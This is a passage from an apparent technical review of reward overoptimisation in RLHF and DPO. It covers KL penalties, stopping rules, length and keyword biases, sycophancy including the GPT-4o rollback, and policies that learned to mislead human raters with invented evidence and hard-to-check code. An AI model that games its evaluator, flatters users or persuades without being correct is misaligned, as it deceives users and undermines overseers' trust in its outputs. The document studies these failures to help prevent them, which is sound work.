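Some methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on preference pairs. The best known is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which starts from the earlier formula for where training settles under a KL penalty. Solving that formula for the reward gives

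r(y) = β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z

where β is the weight of the penalty. Putting this into the Bradley–Terry formula cancels Z, because both outputs in a pair answer the same prompt. DPO can then adjust the policy so that the recorded choices become as probable as possible. It needs no scores and no new outputs from the policy.

DPO can also lead to overoptimisation, even though there is no separate evaluator to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, which use different loss functions. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, with seven penalty weights each, and had GPT-4 compare the results with reference summaries. For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved further from its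 starting point. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, although a simple quadratic in d did about as well. Policies with weak penalties often performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data.

The largest models overoptimised less, and the largest one trained with IPO hardly overoptimised at all. Adding a length correction changed the curve, but quality still fell, so exploiting length can't be the whole cause.

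Rafailov and colleagues propose that quality falls because preference pairs leave most of the policy undetermined. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and one annotator preferred the first to the second while another preferred the second to the first. If the starting policy gives those two answers equal probability, the DPO loss is at its minimum whenever the trained policy does too. The trained policy could split its outputs evenly between them, or it could almost always give the third answer, which nobody has assessed, as long as the first two remain equally likely. In a small artificial task with a single preference pair, all three methods shifted probability to sequences outside the data, and both sequences in the pair became less likely.

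### What a KL penalty can and cannot do

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty had the same effect on quality as stopping training early. The bound of Aouad and colleagues seems to recommend a penalty, since one that keeps the policy within 7.6 nats should prevent overoptimisation if the labels support that distance. But Gao and colleagues found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, whatever the penalty weight. The penalty made policies settle at a shorter distance and raised the small model's score at any given distance, with no gain in quality at that distance. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports similar hacking at every penalty weight from 0.001 to 0.1, according to a stronger judge.

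These findings are compatible with the bound. The evaluator and its labels determine how quality changes with distance, and the penalty determines how far the policy moves. A weak penalty lets the policy move past the point where quality peaks and a strong one stops it before that point, but changing the penalty doesn't raise the peak.

A bad habit can also use up part of the allowed distance. Suppose 2% of the starting policy's outputs end with a friendly closing line. Adding the line to every output uses log 50, or about 3.9 nats, which is about half of the 7.6 that 100,000 comparisons support. The remaining 3.7 nats allow a gain of at most about 2.7σ instead of 3.9σ. If the evaluator rewards the line, the policy can pick up the habit well within the allowed distance. Gao and colleagues warn that a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially while adding little KL divergence.

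A penalty can preserve errors that training would otherwise reduce. In the multiplication experiment where the checker accepted a different wrong answer for each problem, training without a penalty made those wrong answers rarer. Li and colleagues found that a strong penalty kept them at their original share of accepted answers, and accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%.

However, recent evidence suggests that a penalty sometimes does more than determine when training stops. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on general instructions, using a reward model fitted to GPT-4.1 Nano's preferences. GPT-4.1 Nano also compared the final outputs with reference answers. The model won 26.3% of comparisons before reinforcement learning, 44.2% after training without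 a penalty and 52.8% after training with one. All the runs used early stopping, so stopping sooner can't fully explain the difference.

This may be because the algorithms differed. Proximal Policy Optimization already discourages large departures from the policy of a few steps earlier, and Gao and colleagues note that this slows the growth of KL divergence. Ackermann and colleagues used a simpler algorithm without that restraint, so an explicit penalty may have helped more. Nobody seems to have tested this directly.

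The same study shows when a penalty is useful. On grade-school maths problems with a program checking the answers, the penalty lowered a small model's accuracy from 52.1% to 44.2%. When a language model graded the answers instead, a larger policy trained without the penalty fell from 37.5% to 1.9%, while one trained with it reached 55.5%. The grading model was given the correct answers, yet in a similar run a policy raised its scores by adding stray brackets and invented formatting tags.

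Ackermann and colleagues also found two methods that do better than any fixed penalty. The first measures the penalty from a reference policy that training periodically replaces with the current one. In theory this amounts to using a smaller penalty weight, but on a summarisation task with a 1-billion-parameter model, it reached a higher gold score than any fixed weight did. The second drops the KL penalty and instead penalises the size of the gradient, which steers training away from policies where a small change would sharply change the score. The idea is that real quality varies gradually, so a sharp spike in the score is probably a mistake. The gradient penalty raised the win rate from 52.8% to 59.2%.

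So the same reward model can produce a better policy. But the gradient penalty targets sharp errors, and the researchers say they haven't shown that it prevents a policy from settling where the score is wrong over a wide area. An evaluator that gives slightly higher scores to responses with friendly closing lines on nearly every prompt may have that kind of error.

### Knowing when to stop

If a penalty mostly works like early stopping, a developer could leave it out and stop training when quality peaks. But the training score keeps rising past that point, so the developer can't use it to find the peak. Rafailov and colleagues found the same problem with the direct methods, where neither the training loss nor the accuracy with which a DPO policy ranked the preference pairs had much relation to its win rate.

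*EvalStop* (2026) compares several stopping rules. Stopping when the training loss levelled off caught only 38.3% of reward-hacking runs and ended 24.7% of healthy ones, because the loss levels off at about the same stage in both. Stopping at a fixed point in training ended 64.5% of healthy runs. A rule based on a separate evaluation of the policy's outputs ended only 1.5% of healthy runs, and 98.3% of the runs it stopped were hacking. Like any gold score, the separate evaluation can't reveal a bias it shares with the reward.

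Stopping training early can also allow gains that a KL penalty would prevent. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), early stopping guided by a reward-hacking detector beat training with a KL penalty on the same reward model, as judged by GPT-4. The paper attributes this to the penalty restricting the policy throughout training, even while the reward model is still reliable.

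### Fresh labels on the policy's own outputs

Stopping at the peak gets the most out of one set of labels. To go further, developers can collect new comparisons between outputs of the current policy, fit a new reward model and continue. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula implies if training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds. Each round covers d/k and gains (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), so together they gain

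R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The extra term is βd log k. Rederiving the peak with this term shows that k rounds move it k times as far out and make it k times as high. The formula assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that distances add up. Gao and colleagues expect it to break down when the rounds become very short.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of RLHF, each adding labels for 1,000 instructions. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy 410 million and the reward models mostly 70 million. The gap between the reward model's score and the gold score narrowed with every round. After one round, policies that moved more than about 200 nats from their starting point had gold scores below zero, but after four rounds, gold scores stayed above zero even at those distances. Most of the improvement came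 in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

Pooling the labels from all the rounds worked best. Using only the newest labels also helped a lot, even though it gave the reward model no more data than it had in the first round. So the benefit comes partly from having labels on the kind of output the policy now produces. Aouad and colleagues' bound doesn't cover this case, since it assumes that nobody uses information about quality to choose which responses to compare.

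The starting point for each round also mattered, and the most reliable was the original fine-tuned policy, trained each time against the improved reward model. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the latest policy, as the formula for k rounds assumes, a policy that had overoptimised in the second round never recovered, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. By then its outputs had lost much of their variety, which left few distinct outputs for training to reinforce. Better labels seem to prevent overoptimisation more easily than they reverse it.

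The direct methods have a similar remedy. According to the survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), versions that update their comparisons with outputs from the current policy can reveal ranking errors that a fixed dataset would miss, though they still learn only from what that policy produces.

Collecting labels in every round is slow, so two recent methods update the reward model during training instead. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies, and a policy that apologised more and more until training collapsed. The paper's method gives the reward model access to the policy's internal activations, so that the scores can adapt as the policy changes. The method in *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) updates the reward model at every step, using the policy's latest outputs. It discards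 the ambiguous outputs and sorts the rest into good and bad examples using the reward model's own scores. This may keep the reward model up to date with the policy's outputs, but it adds no outside judgment of quality. If the reward model already overrates apologies, it will presumably sort them into the good examples.

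## Evaluator preferences that policies have learned to serve

A reward model may overrate apologies because annotators liked them, or because apologies happened to appear in answers the annotators preferred for other reasons. A prompted judge's preferences come from its own earlier training. The remedy depends on the source. Cleaner labels won't change a prompted judge, and a reward model that predicts annotators' choices more accurately will also reproduce their mistakes more closely.

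### Length

Developers noticed early that reinforcement learning made outputs longer, and most dismissed this as a side effect of the algorithm. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the gain in reward came from length. They used Proximal Policy Optimization to train 7-billion-parameter models on three kinds of preference: people's choices between long answers (WebGPT), upvotes on technical questions (Stack Exchange) and automatically generated preferences in conversations (RLCD). To separate the effect of length from other effects, they grouped outputs into 20-token length bands and compared scores within each band before and after training.

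They also trained policies with a formula instead of the reward model. The formula scored each response only on its length, as 1 − |length/L − 1|, where L was a target such as 156 tokens. A simulated panel of annotators, built from OpenAI's models, then compared each trained policy with its starting policy.

| Preference data | Tokens before | Tokens after | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate, reward model | Win rate, length formula |
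|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack Exchange | 203 | 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The length formula did about as well as the reward model on all three datasets. Any preference the panel may have for longer answers can't fully explain this result. On WebGPT, the policy trained on the length formula won 56% of comparisons with answers averaging 118 tokens, while picking the longest of eight outputs from the starting policy gave answers that averaged 141 tokens but won only 48%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetition, so the policy lengthened its answers by adding description.

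Annotators account for only part of the preference for length. The preference data leaned slightly towards longer answers, but the WebGPT reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. Balancing the data by length removed the correlation and lowered the model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing, so the model seems to have learned little apart from length. On RLCD, balancing only reduced the correlation from 0.67 to 0.62.

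Deducting points for length cut the average output on RLCD from 94 tokens to 72, still above the starting average of 59. The panel preferred the penalised policy to the unpenalised one in only 44% of comparisons. On the other two datasets, training with the penalty did not raise the reward. Rafailov and colleagues found that, with DPO, correcting for length does not stop overoptimisation through other features.

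Other remedies change the reward model. ODIN, a method from 2024, separates length from quality inside it, which requires retraining. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, instead edit a finished reward model. The reward models they edit compute a list of numbers h for each output and score it as w·h + b, where w is a list of weights and b a constant. The researchers estimate the direction C in which h tends to move as answers get longer, and replace w with

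w − λ × (w·C / C·C) × C

With λ = 1, the score no longer changes when h moves along C. The method uses the λ that changes the scores most while keeping the loss of accuracy on ordinary preference pairs within a set limit. It includes similar edits for attributes such as formatting, confidence, hedging, sycophancy and emoji. For each new dataset, it selects the edits for the attributes that most strongly influence the scores, which requires no preference labels.

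Liu and colleagues trained two small models with GRPO, using the original and edited versions of a 7-billion-parameter reward model, to see what a policy learns from the edited scores. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the results. Lower ratings are better for verbosity and sycophancy.

| Policy | Reward model | Quality (1–10) | Verbosity | Sycophancy | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | No training | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
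| Qwen3-4B | Original | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
| Qwen3-4B | Edited | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | No training | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Original | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Edited | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

Training against the original reward model lengthened Qwen's answers by 57 words and raised their quality by 0.05, while training against the edited one added 11 words and raised quality by 0.29. For Llama, the edit made no difference to quality but removed the extra words and most of the sycophancy. These effects are modest and rest on one language model's ratings, but the edit doesn't seem to do any harm.

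### Features that accompany good answers

A reward model can learn a bias that its annotators don't share. Annotators usually compare outputs from the policy. Suppose the policy's better answers tend to mention a certain brand. Annotators pick the better answer, but the label doesn't record why. If answers that mention the brand win 60% of comparisons against answers that don't, a reward model that could detect only the brand would give it a bonus of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A reward model that measured quality perfectly would give the brand no bonus, and real ones probably fall somewhere in between, because a brand name is easier to detect than a sound argument.

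In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter model in which they had linked answer quality to a keyword. When a prompt contained the phrase "can you", the model wrote either a good answer that included the word "AI" or a worse answer without it. GPT-4.1 ranked four answers to each prompt, and the best and worst became a preference pair. Only the preferred answer contained "AI" in 41% of pairs, and only the rejected answer did in 0.12%.

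Given two answers with similar content, GPT-4.1 chose the one without the keyword "AI" 79% of the time. But the reward model trained on its rankings gave the higher score to the answer with "AI" in 77% of such pairs. After reinforcement learning, nearly every answer contained the word, up from 19%.

A weaker association had a smaller effect. When answers with the keyword were only slightly better, choosing the best of 16 outputs raised its frequency from 11% to 33%. When they were no better, the frequency did not rise. Reward models fitted to the same labels can also make other models use the keyword more often. Hahm and colleagues used such reward models to train two models that had no such association, and the keyword's frequency rose from 10% to 21% in one and from 11% to 15% in the other.

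Replacing the reward model doesn't solve the problem if the policy's best answers still contain the keyword. Four independent reward models scored answers without the keyword higher when the content was similar, yet best-of-n selection with each of them made the keyword more common. Collecting fresh labels eventually slowed its spread, because by then both answers in most pairs contained it, but quality also improved more slowly. Two reward models designed to resist hacking limited the keyword to 59% and 67% of answers, with win rates of 64% and 70% against the starting policy. With a third, the keyword reached 100% of answers and the win rate was above 90%.

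The trade-off may be so severe because the researchers had taught the policy to write well only with the keyword. They leave open whether ordinary training produces such associations. Length seems to be a milder natural example, since longer answers often contain more information.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy usually means endorsing a user's belief even when it is wrong. Human raters are one source of it. Sharma and colleagues found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when a policy learns to serve such a preference.

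In a Bradley–Terry reward model that fits the preferences exactly, the average score gap between agreeing and correcting answers equals the average log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing one. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth. They choose agreement in 54% of comparisons overall, but the average log-odds is about −0.09, so correcting answers score higher on average. This happens because the strong preference for correction in the tenth pair outweighs the mild preferences for agreement in the other nine.

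But the average gap settles the matter only when training pushes gently. Let p be the share of the starting policy's answers that agree with a user's false claim. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/β) over those answers and m₀ the same average over the answers that correct the user, where r is the score and β the weight of the KL penalty. Using the formula for where training settles, the share that agree after training is

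p × m₁ / (p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀)

so agreement increases exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. Suppose 20% of answers agree at first, and every correction scores 1. Nine-tenths of the agreeing answers score 0.5, and the rest, perhaps the most charming ones, score 2. Agreeing answers average only 0.65, so the reward model appears to favour honesty. With β = 1, training does reduce agreement, to 17%. With β = 0.25, agreement rises to 58%, because the exponential gives the few top scores most of the weight.

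Shapira and colleagues then measured the gap in public reward models. For each question with a mistaken user belief, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The corrections had the higher average score on most questions, but the agreeing answers did on roughly 30 to 40%. Choosing the highest-scoring of many outputs increased agreement on those 30 to 40% and reduced it on the others, which supports their theory.

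As a remedy, they propose subtracting a penalty whenever an answer endorses a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops agreement from rising is β log(m₁/m₀), which is about 0.43 in the example with β = 0.25. They prove that this penalty changes the trained policy as little as possible, but they did not test it. The penalty requires a detector for agreement, which the policy might learn to evade, for instance by supporting the user's view through selective framing.

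In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, more sycophantic. It began withdrawing the update three days after completing the rollout. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably added to the sycophancy.

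OpenAI calls this explanation an early assessment, and it had also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gave a simpler explanation, that OpenAI had focused too much on short-term feedback. Neither explanation separates the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

OpenAI's testing failed to stop the update. Automated evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the positive user data. Its trials use thumbs ratings among other measures, so a model trained partly on user approval was also tested partly on user approval. OpenAI has since begun adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and has committed to letting qualitative concerns block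 a release.

Thumbs ratings may be especially prone to this bias because the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that such ratings produce more sycophancy than ratings by independent annotators, since users who hold a mistaken belief will tend to reward answers that match it.

### Answers that convince without being correct

Raters can also try to reward correct answers and fail. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied this using two tasks with known correct answers. In one, the policy chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program.

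For the questions, one reward model was trained on human judgments of such arguments and another on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare answers from two models. Human ratings of programs were too few to train a reward model, so a program earned the reward by passing the two simplest tests for its problem. This rule imitated how students had checked programs in a pilot study.

The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter policies with Proximal Policy Optimization. They gave 35 experienced readers up to three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 programming students up to ten minutes to judge each program.

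| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Human error rate before | Human error rate after | Wrong outputs approved before | Wrong outputs approved after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% | – | 18.3 points higher |

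Approval rose in every case while correctness barely changed. With the task-specific reward model, readers did worse than chance. The last two columns cover only the problems that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which problems it got wrong can't explain the increase.

After training, the policies defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and with consistent arguments built on false claims. Their programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the errors that people usually look for. The policies did not need to observe people to mislead them, because the methods they learned from the reward model or the simple tests also worked on people.

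The problem arose even with the task-specific reward model, which was trained on labels from people who had no time limit. Still, three minutes is a short time to check an argument about a 5,000-token passage, and the right answers had come from careful readers without a time limit. The policies were also small, and if they couldn't answer the questions more accurately, better persuasion may have been the only way left to raise the reward. A more capable policy might have improved at both accuracy and persuasion.

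Detection is difficult. Wen and colleagues tried a method that uses a model's internal activations. It had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model trained to write them on purpose, but it did no better than chance here. A simpler remedy for programs is to base the reward on passing every test, which was possible here because each problem came with 34 tests on average, but essays have no such tests.

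### The preferences of prompted judges

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, measured the preferences that judges already have. They started with pairs of responses that people had compared. To test for a bias towards confident wording, for example, they had a language model make the better response less assertive and the worse one more assertive, changing as little else as possible. A second model discarded pairs in which the rewriting seemed to have changed which response was better. The table gives the percentage of a judge's correct choices that became wrong after the change.

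| Evaluator | Type | Length | Formatting | Assertiveness | Sycophancy | All biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Prompted judge | 11.2 | 22.1 | 5.9 | 8.1 | 10.2 |
| o4-mini | Prompted judge | 30.5 | 13.7 | 10.3 | 14.8 | 12.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | Prompted judge | 41.2 | 22.4 | 17.7 | 26.9 | 22.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Reward model | 15.5 | 20.4 | 6.3 | 13.7 | 11.4 |
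| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | Reward model | 38.2 | 35.2 | 20.7 | 19.8 | 23.3 |

The last column also includes other biases, such as a preference for whichever response comes first, and it covers fewer kinds of bias for reward models than for judges. The two reward models were equally accurate on the original pairs, at about 83%, but one was twice as sensitive to the changes, a difference that ordinary accuracy tests would not reveal.

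The lowest figures probably overstate the bias, because some choices also changed from wrong to right. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 384 choices became wrong and 291 became right. For the much older GPT-3.5-Turbo, 1,087 became wrong and 118 became right, which is much stronger evidence of a consistent bias.

Zhou and colleagues reduced these biases by training judges on pairs in which the worse response had the feature the judges were biased toward, and the judges largely kept their general accuracy. They did not train policies on the judges' scores, so their results show which habits a judge might reward but not how quickly a policy would learn them.

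Self-praise, such as a note claiming that an essay meets every criterion in the rubric, is a plausible example. Policies in CHERRL learned it, but only with a bonus the researchers added. The evidence about unmodified judges is less direct. The sycophancy test, which covers answers that agree with or flatter the user, changed 27% of Qwen3-8B's correct choices. A judge that overrates flattery may also overrate self-praise, but Zhou and colleagues did not test that.

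### Translations, captions and summaries

Training against an imperfect evaluator is older than chat models. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) describes how researchers used reinforcement learning to train systems for translation, image captioning and summarisation. The reward usually measured how many words or short phrases an output shared with a human-written reference text.

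Such a score rewards the right words more than readable sentences. If the reference is "the ferry leaves at nine", a score that counted only single words would give full marks to "nine ferry the at leaves". The trained systems produced high-scoring text that wasn't fluent. Wen and colleagues cite a 2017 summarisation system whose summaries were barely readable.

Researchers responded by designing additional rewards or by mixing in supervised training on the reference texts, which pulled the outputs back towards ordinary language. Later they replaced word overlap with learned metrics that compare meaning. Gehrmann reports that this greatly reduced reward hacking, though he gives no figures. Changing what the evaluator measures seems to have worked best of these remedies, but the problem was unusually easy to spot because anyone who read the outputs could see what was wrong.

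### Biases that nobody has named

BiasReducer can correct only the attributes its designers listed, and correcting one may leave most of the bias. On Zhou and colleagues' benchmark, the single edit that worked best on validation data raised accuracy by only 1 point on average, while combinations chosen for that benchmark raised it by 6.9. On another test, where style and people's preferences conflict, the combined edits raised average accuracy from 33% to 51%, which is no better than guessing.

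Some biases are hard to list. Length is easy to count, but developers have no comparable surface feature to remove when a reward model overrates well-presented false evidence. Other biases may come from circumstances that developers don't record. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful working conditions could shift many annotators' preferences in the same direction, although they have no data yet.

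Removing a large bias can also make a small one spread faster. Suppose quality varies within a group of outputs with a standard deviation of 0.1, a length bias adds unrelated variation with a standard deviation of 0.2, and an unnoticed habit raises the score by 0.05. GRPO divides score differences by the group's combined standard deviation, about 0.22, so the habit adds about 0.22 to an output's advantage. Without the length bias, the standard deviation falls to about 0.1 and the habit adds about 0.5. Real differences in quality are amplified by the same factor, so removing the length bias is still worthwhile.

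The GRPO runs don't establish how much this matters in practice, because Liu and colleagues tracked only overall quality and three attributes already on the list to correct (length, verbosity and sycophancy). Quality did not noticeably fall after the edit, which suggests that no other habit did obvious damage. But persuasive errors like those Wen and colleagues found could raise a quality rating.

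## What a policy takes from its evaluator to new questions

A friendly closing line suits almost any prompt, so a policy that learns to add one on some prompts will add one on others. Developers hope a judge's knowledge carries over in the same way, so that a policy trained by a well-informed judge gives better answers to questions the judge never scored. Yue and Vance (2026) tested this in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, using short factual questions with known answers.

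### Learning when to answer

Two models, Llama-3.1-8B and the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, were trained to answer questions from memory or reply "I don't know". A grader here is whatever supplies the reward, including an answer key. An answer earned 1 if the grader accepted it and 0 if the grader rejected it, while "I don't know" earned 0.5. Answering therefore has a higher expected reward than "I don't know" only when the grader would accept the answer more than half the time. Each of the 814 runs trained a model with GRPO for 120 steps on 750 questions from one of three trivia collections, then tested it on about 750 new questions.

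The graders included an answer key, five judges about the same size as the policies, the much stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, and a judge that could see the correct answer. In other runs, the researchers chose by hand where a grader would make errors.

Each of the five smaller judges estimated the probability that an answer was right. At a threshold of 0.5, the judge Qwen3.5-9B accepted 70 to 80% of the untrained models' answers, many of them wrong, and the policies trained against it learned to answer almost everything. To teach abstention, Yue and Vance raised the threshold. In the strictest case, a judge accepted only 35% of answers. On the PopQA collection, 83% of Llama's answers were right, so a judge that strict has to reject more than half of the right ones.

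### Verdicts on single answers

When a lenient judge rewarded a wrong answer, the policy memorised it for that question only. On training questions, judges accepted their own policy's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, compared with 3 points on new questions.

One artificial grader accepted an arbitrary 35% of wrong answers, chosen by a formula with no pattern a model could learn. After a policy trained against this grader, the grader accepted 83 to 85% of the policy's wrong answers on the training questions and 35 to 36% on new ones, which is no better than chance.

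Correct verdicts hardly carried over either. Yue and Vance compared each trained policy with a simple rule applied to the untrained model. The untrained model answered each question 32 times, and the rule abstained where those answers agreed least, matching the trained policy's overall abstention rate. They scored both by the training reward, recalculated with the true answers and multiplied by 100. Policies trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points below the rule on average. Those trained with Sonnet scored 0.3 above it, and those whose judge saw the correct answer scored 1.0 above it, but neither gain was statistically distinguishable from zero.

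An average could hide new knowledge if the policy gained on some questions and lost on others, so the researchers also tracked individual answers. With these three graders, 1.5 to 2.0 answers per hundred changed from wrong to right and 1.1 to 1.5 from right to wrong. Some answers change even when the grader supplies no knowledge. After subtracting those changes, the researchers found that the graders' knowledge added 0.4 to 1.2 correct answers per hundred new questions.

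Training was still useful because the policy learned to do in one attempt roughly what had taken 32 samples and a vote. But the information was already in the model. Yue and Vance used the same 750 questions to fit a simple classifier that predicted from the untrained model's internal activations whether its answer would be right. Abstaining when the classifier predicted an error scored within 0.4 points of training with the answer key on two collections and four to six points higher on the third.

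### The capitals of former states

A judge's verdicts on a whole kind of question carried over to new questions much more strongly. Yue and Vance wrote a test list of 270 former states and 65 present-day ones, none of which appeared in training. Before training, Llama correctly named the capitals of 187 of the former states and all 65 present-day ones. After training with the Qwen3.5 judge at its strictest threshold, it answered "I don't know" for 98% of those 187 and about 1% of the 65. For the Roman Empire, it answered Rome in all 32 samples before training and abstained in all six runs afterward.

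Only 17 of the 750 training questions were about the capital of a former state. Llama answered twelve of them correctly, but the judge rejected eleven of those answers. For example, it rejected Rome as the capital of the Roman Republic because it gave that answer a 96% chance of being correct, and its threshold was about 98%.

The trained Llama model could still recall the capitals it had refused to name. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know" in its output, it named 94% of them correctly.

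Strictness accounts for part of the loss. When Llama was trained with a grader that rejected right answers at random, and abstained equally often overall, it refused questions about 50% of the former capitals it had known. To isolate the rest of the loss, Yue and Vance copied a judge's rejections onto the training questions and changed only the verdicts on the twelve capitals. The table shows the percentage of known former capitals on the test list that the resulting policies refused to answer questions about.

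| Right answers rejected, of twelve | Strict grader, Llama | Strict grader, Qwen | More lenient grader, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% | 5% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% | – |
| 8 | 91% | 81% | – |
| 12 | 97% | 76% | 90% |

The strict grader copied the Mistral judge and accepted 35% of answers. The more lenient one copied the Qwen3.5 judge and accepted as many answers as the answer key did. Changing twelve of its verdicts from accept to reject raised refusals from 5% to 90%. All three runs with those answers rejected ended with far more refusals than any of the three with them accepted.

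The way GRPO calculates advantages helps explain why a few verdicts matter so much. Suppose a group contains seven answers of "Rome" and one "I don't know", which scores 0.5. If the judge rejects Rome, the other seven answers score 0 and the abstention gets an advantage of +2.65. If the judge accepts Rome, they score 1 and the abstention's advantage is −2.65. Changing one verdict therefore reverses the update. Similar rejections can also add up across questions, as the shared wrong answers did in Li and colleagues' multiplication experiment.

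The policy also turned a difference in the judge's rejection rates into a nearly absolute rule. The OLMo judge at its strictest threshold rejected 84% of Llama's right answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day ones. After training against that judge, Llama refused 89% of questions about former states and 5% of those about present-day ones. If a policy can't predict individual verdicts, such a rule raises its expected reward. Answering would earn about 0.16 on average for former states and 0.54 for present-day ones, compared with 0.5 for abstaining. Expected reward can't be the full explanation, because a rule based on it failed to predict the differences between judges.

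### Losses that averages hide

A developer might not notice this. With the Qwen3.5 judge at the more lenient threshold, Llama earned almost as much true reward as at the default threshold and gave only a third as many wrong answers. It abstained on 26% of new questions, which doesn't look alarming, but it also abstained on 42% of the questions about former capitals whose answers it had known.

Even at the strictest threshold, policies trained against the judges withheld 25.5 known answers per hundred new questions, compared with 26.6 for policies that abstained equally often but were trained with graders that rejected right answers at random. The judges changed which answers the policies withheld, which neither accuracy nor the abstention rate measures. Yue and Vance recommend counting a judge's rejections for each kind of question before training, and the policy's refusals for each kind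 afterwards.

The same thing happened with questions of the form "In what country is X?". On new questions that Llama had answered correctly in at least 31 of 32 samples, policies trained with strict judges refused 83% of the time. The refusal rate was 42% after training with random rejections of similar strictness, and 3% after training with the answer key.

Combining judges did not help here. A jury of all five judges, deciding by majority vote, rejected ten or eleven of the twelve right answers, depending on the policy, and the policies trained against it refused to name 85% (Qwen) and 95% (Llama) of the capitals they had known. On PopQA, when one of the four judges compared rejected a right answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76 to 88% of the time. The jury was better than its members at telling right answers from wrong ones, and a looser version rejected only two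 to four of the twelve, but the researchers did not train with that version.

An answer key can do similar damage. On the NQ-open collection, the key rejected 37 to 39% of the answers that a separate check judged correct, often because its reference answers were too narrow. The rejections affected all kinds of questions, so policies learned to abstain in general. Llama abstained on 70% of new questions, and four of six Qwen runs ended up answering "I don't know" to everything.

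### What carries over and why

To compare different kinds of grading error on one scale, Yue and Vance divide each kind's effect on new questions by its effect on training questions.

| Grading error | Share of the effect that carried over |
|---|---|
| Accepting arbitrary wrong answers | 1% |
| Accepting wrong answers that other judges reject | 9% |
| Rejecting the right answers that a strict judge rejects | 17–27% |
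| Accepting long wrong answers | 67% |
| Rejecting right answers on eight recognisable kinds of question | 77–87% |

What the evaluator rewards carries over to new questions more when the policy can recognize it from the question or from the form of its own answer. In all eight runs that rewarded long answers, the policy also gave longer answers to new questions. A change in form can also improve accuracy. After training with the OLMo judge, Llama began answering NQ-open questions in full sentences, with answers about twice as long as before, and it correctly answered about a third of the questions it had previously got wrong. Most of the newly correct answers that the researchers read simply corrected a date or place, though a few were marked generously.

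Yue and Vance explain this by pointing out that a reward can only favour some of the policy's own answers over others during training. The grader is absent on a new question, so the policy has to rely on its own confidence and on whatever it has learned about kinds of question and forms of answer.

This is one preprint about small models, short answers and 120 steps of training, and most of its comparisons use two to six runs. Training used a fairly strong KL penalty. Without it, the models changed between 22% and 94% of their answers to new questions, and accuracy fell by half in two Llama runs with a lenient judge. So the finding that training barely changes a policy's knowledge may depend on the penalty.

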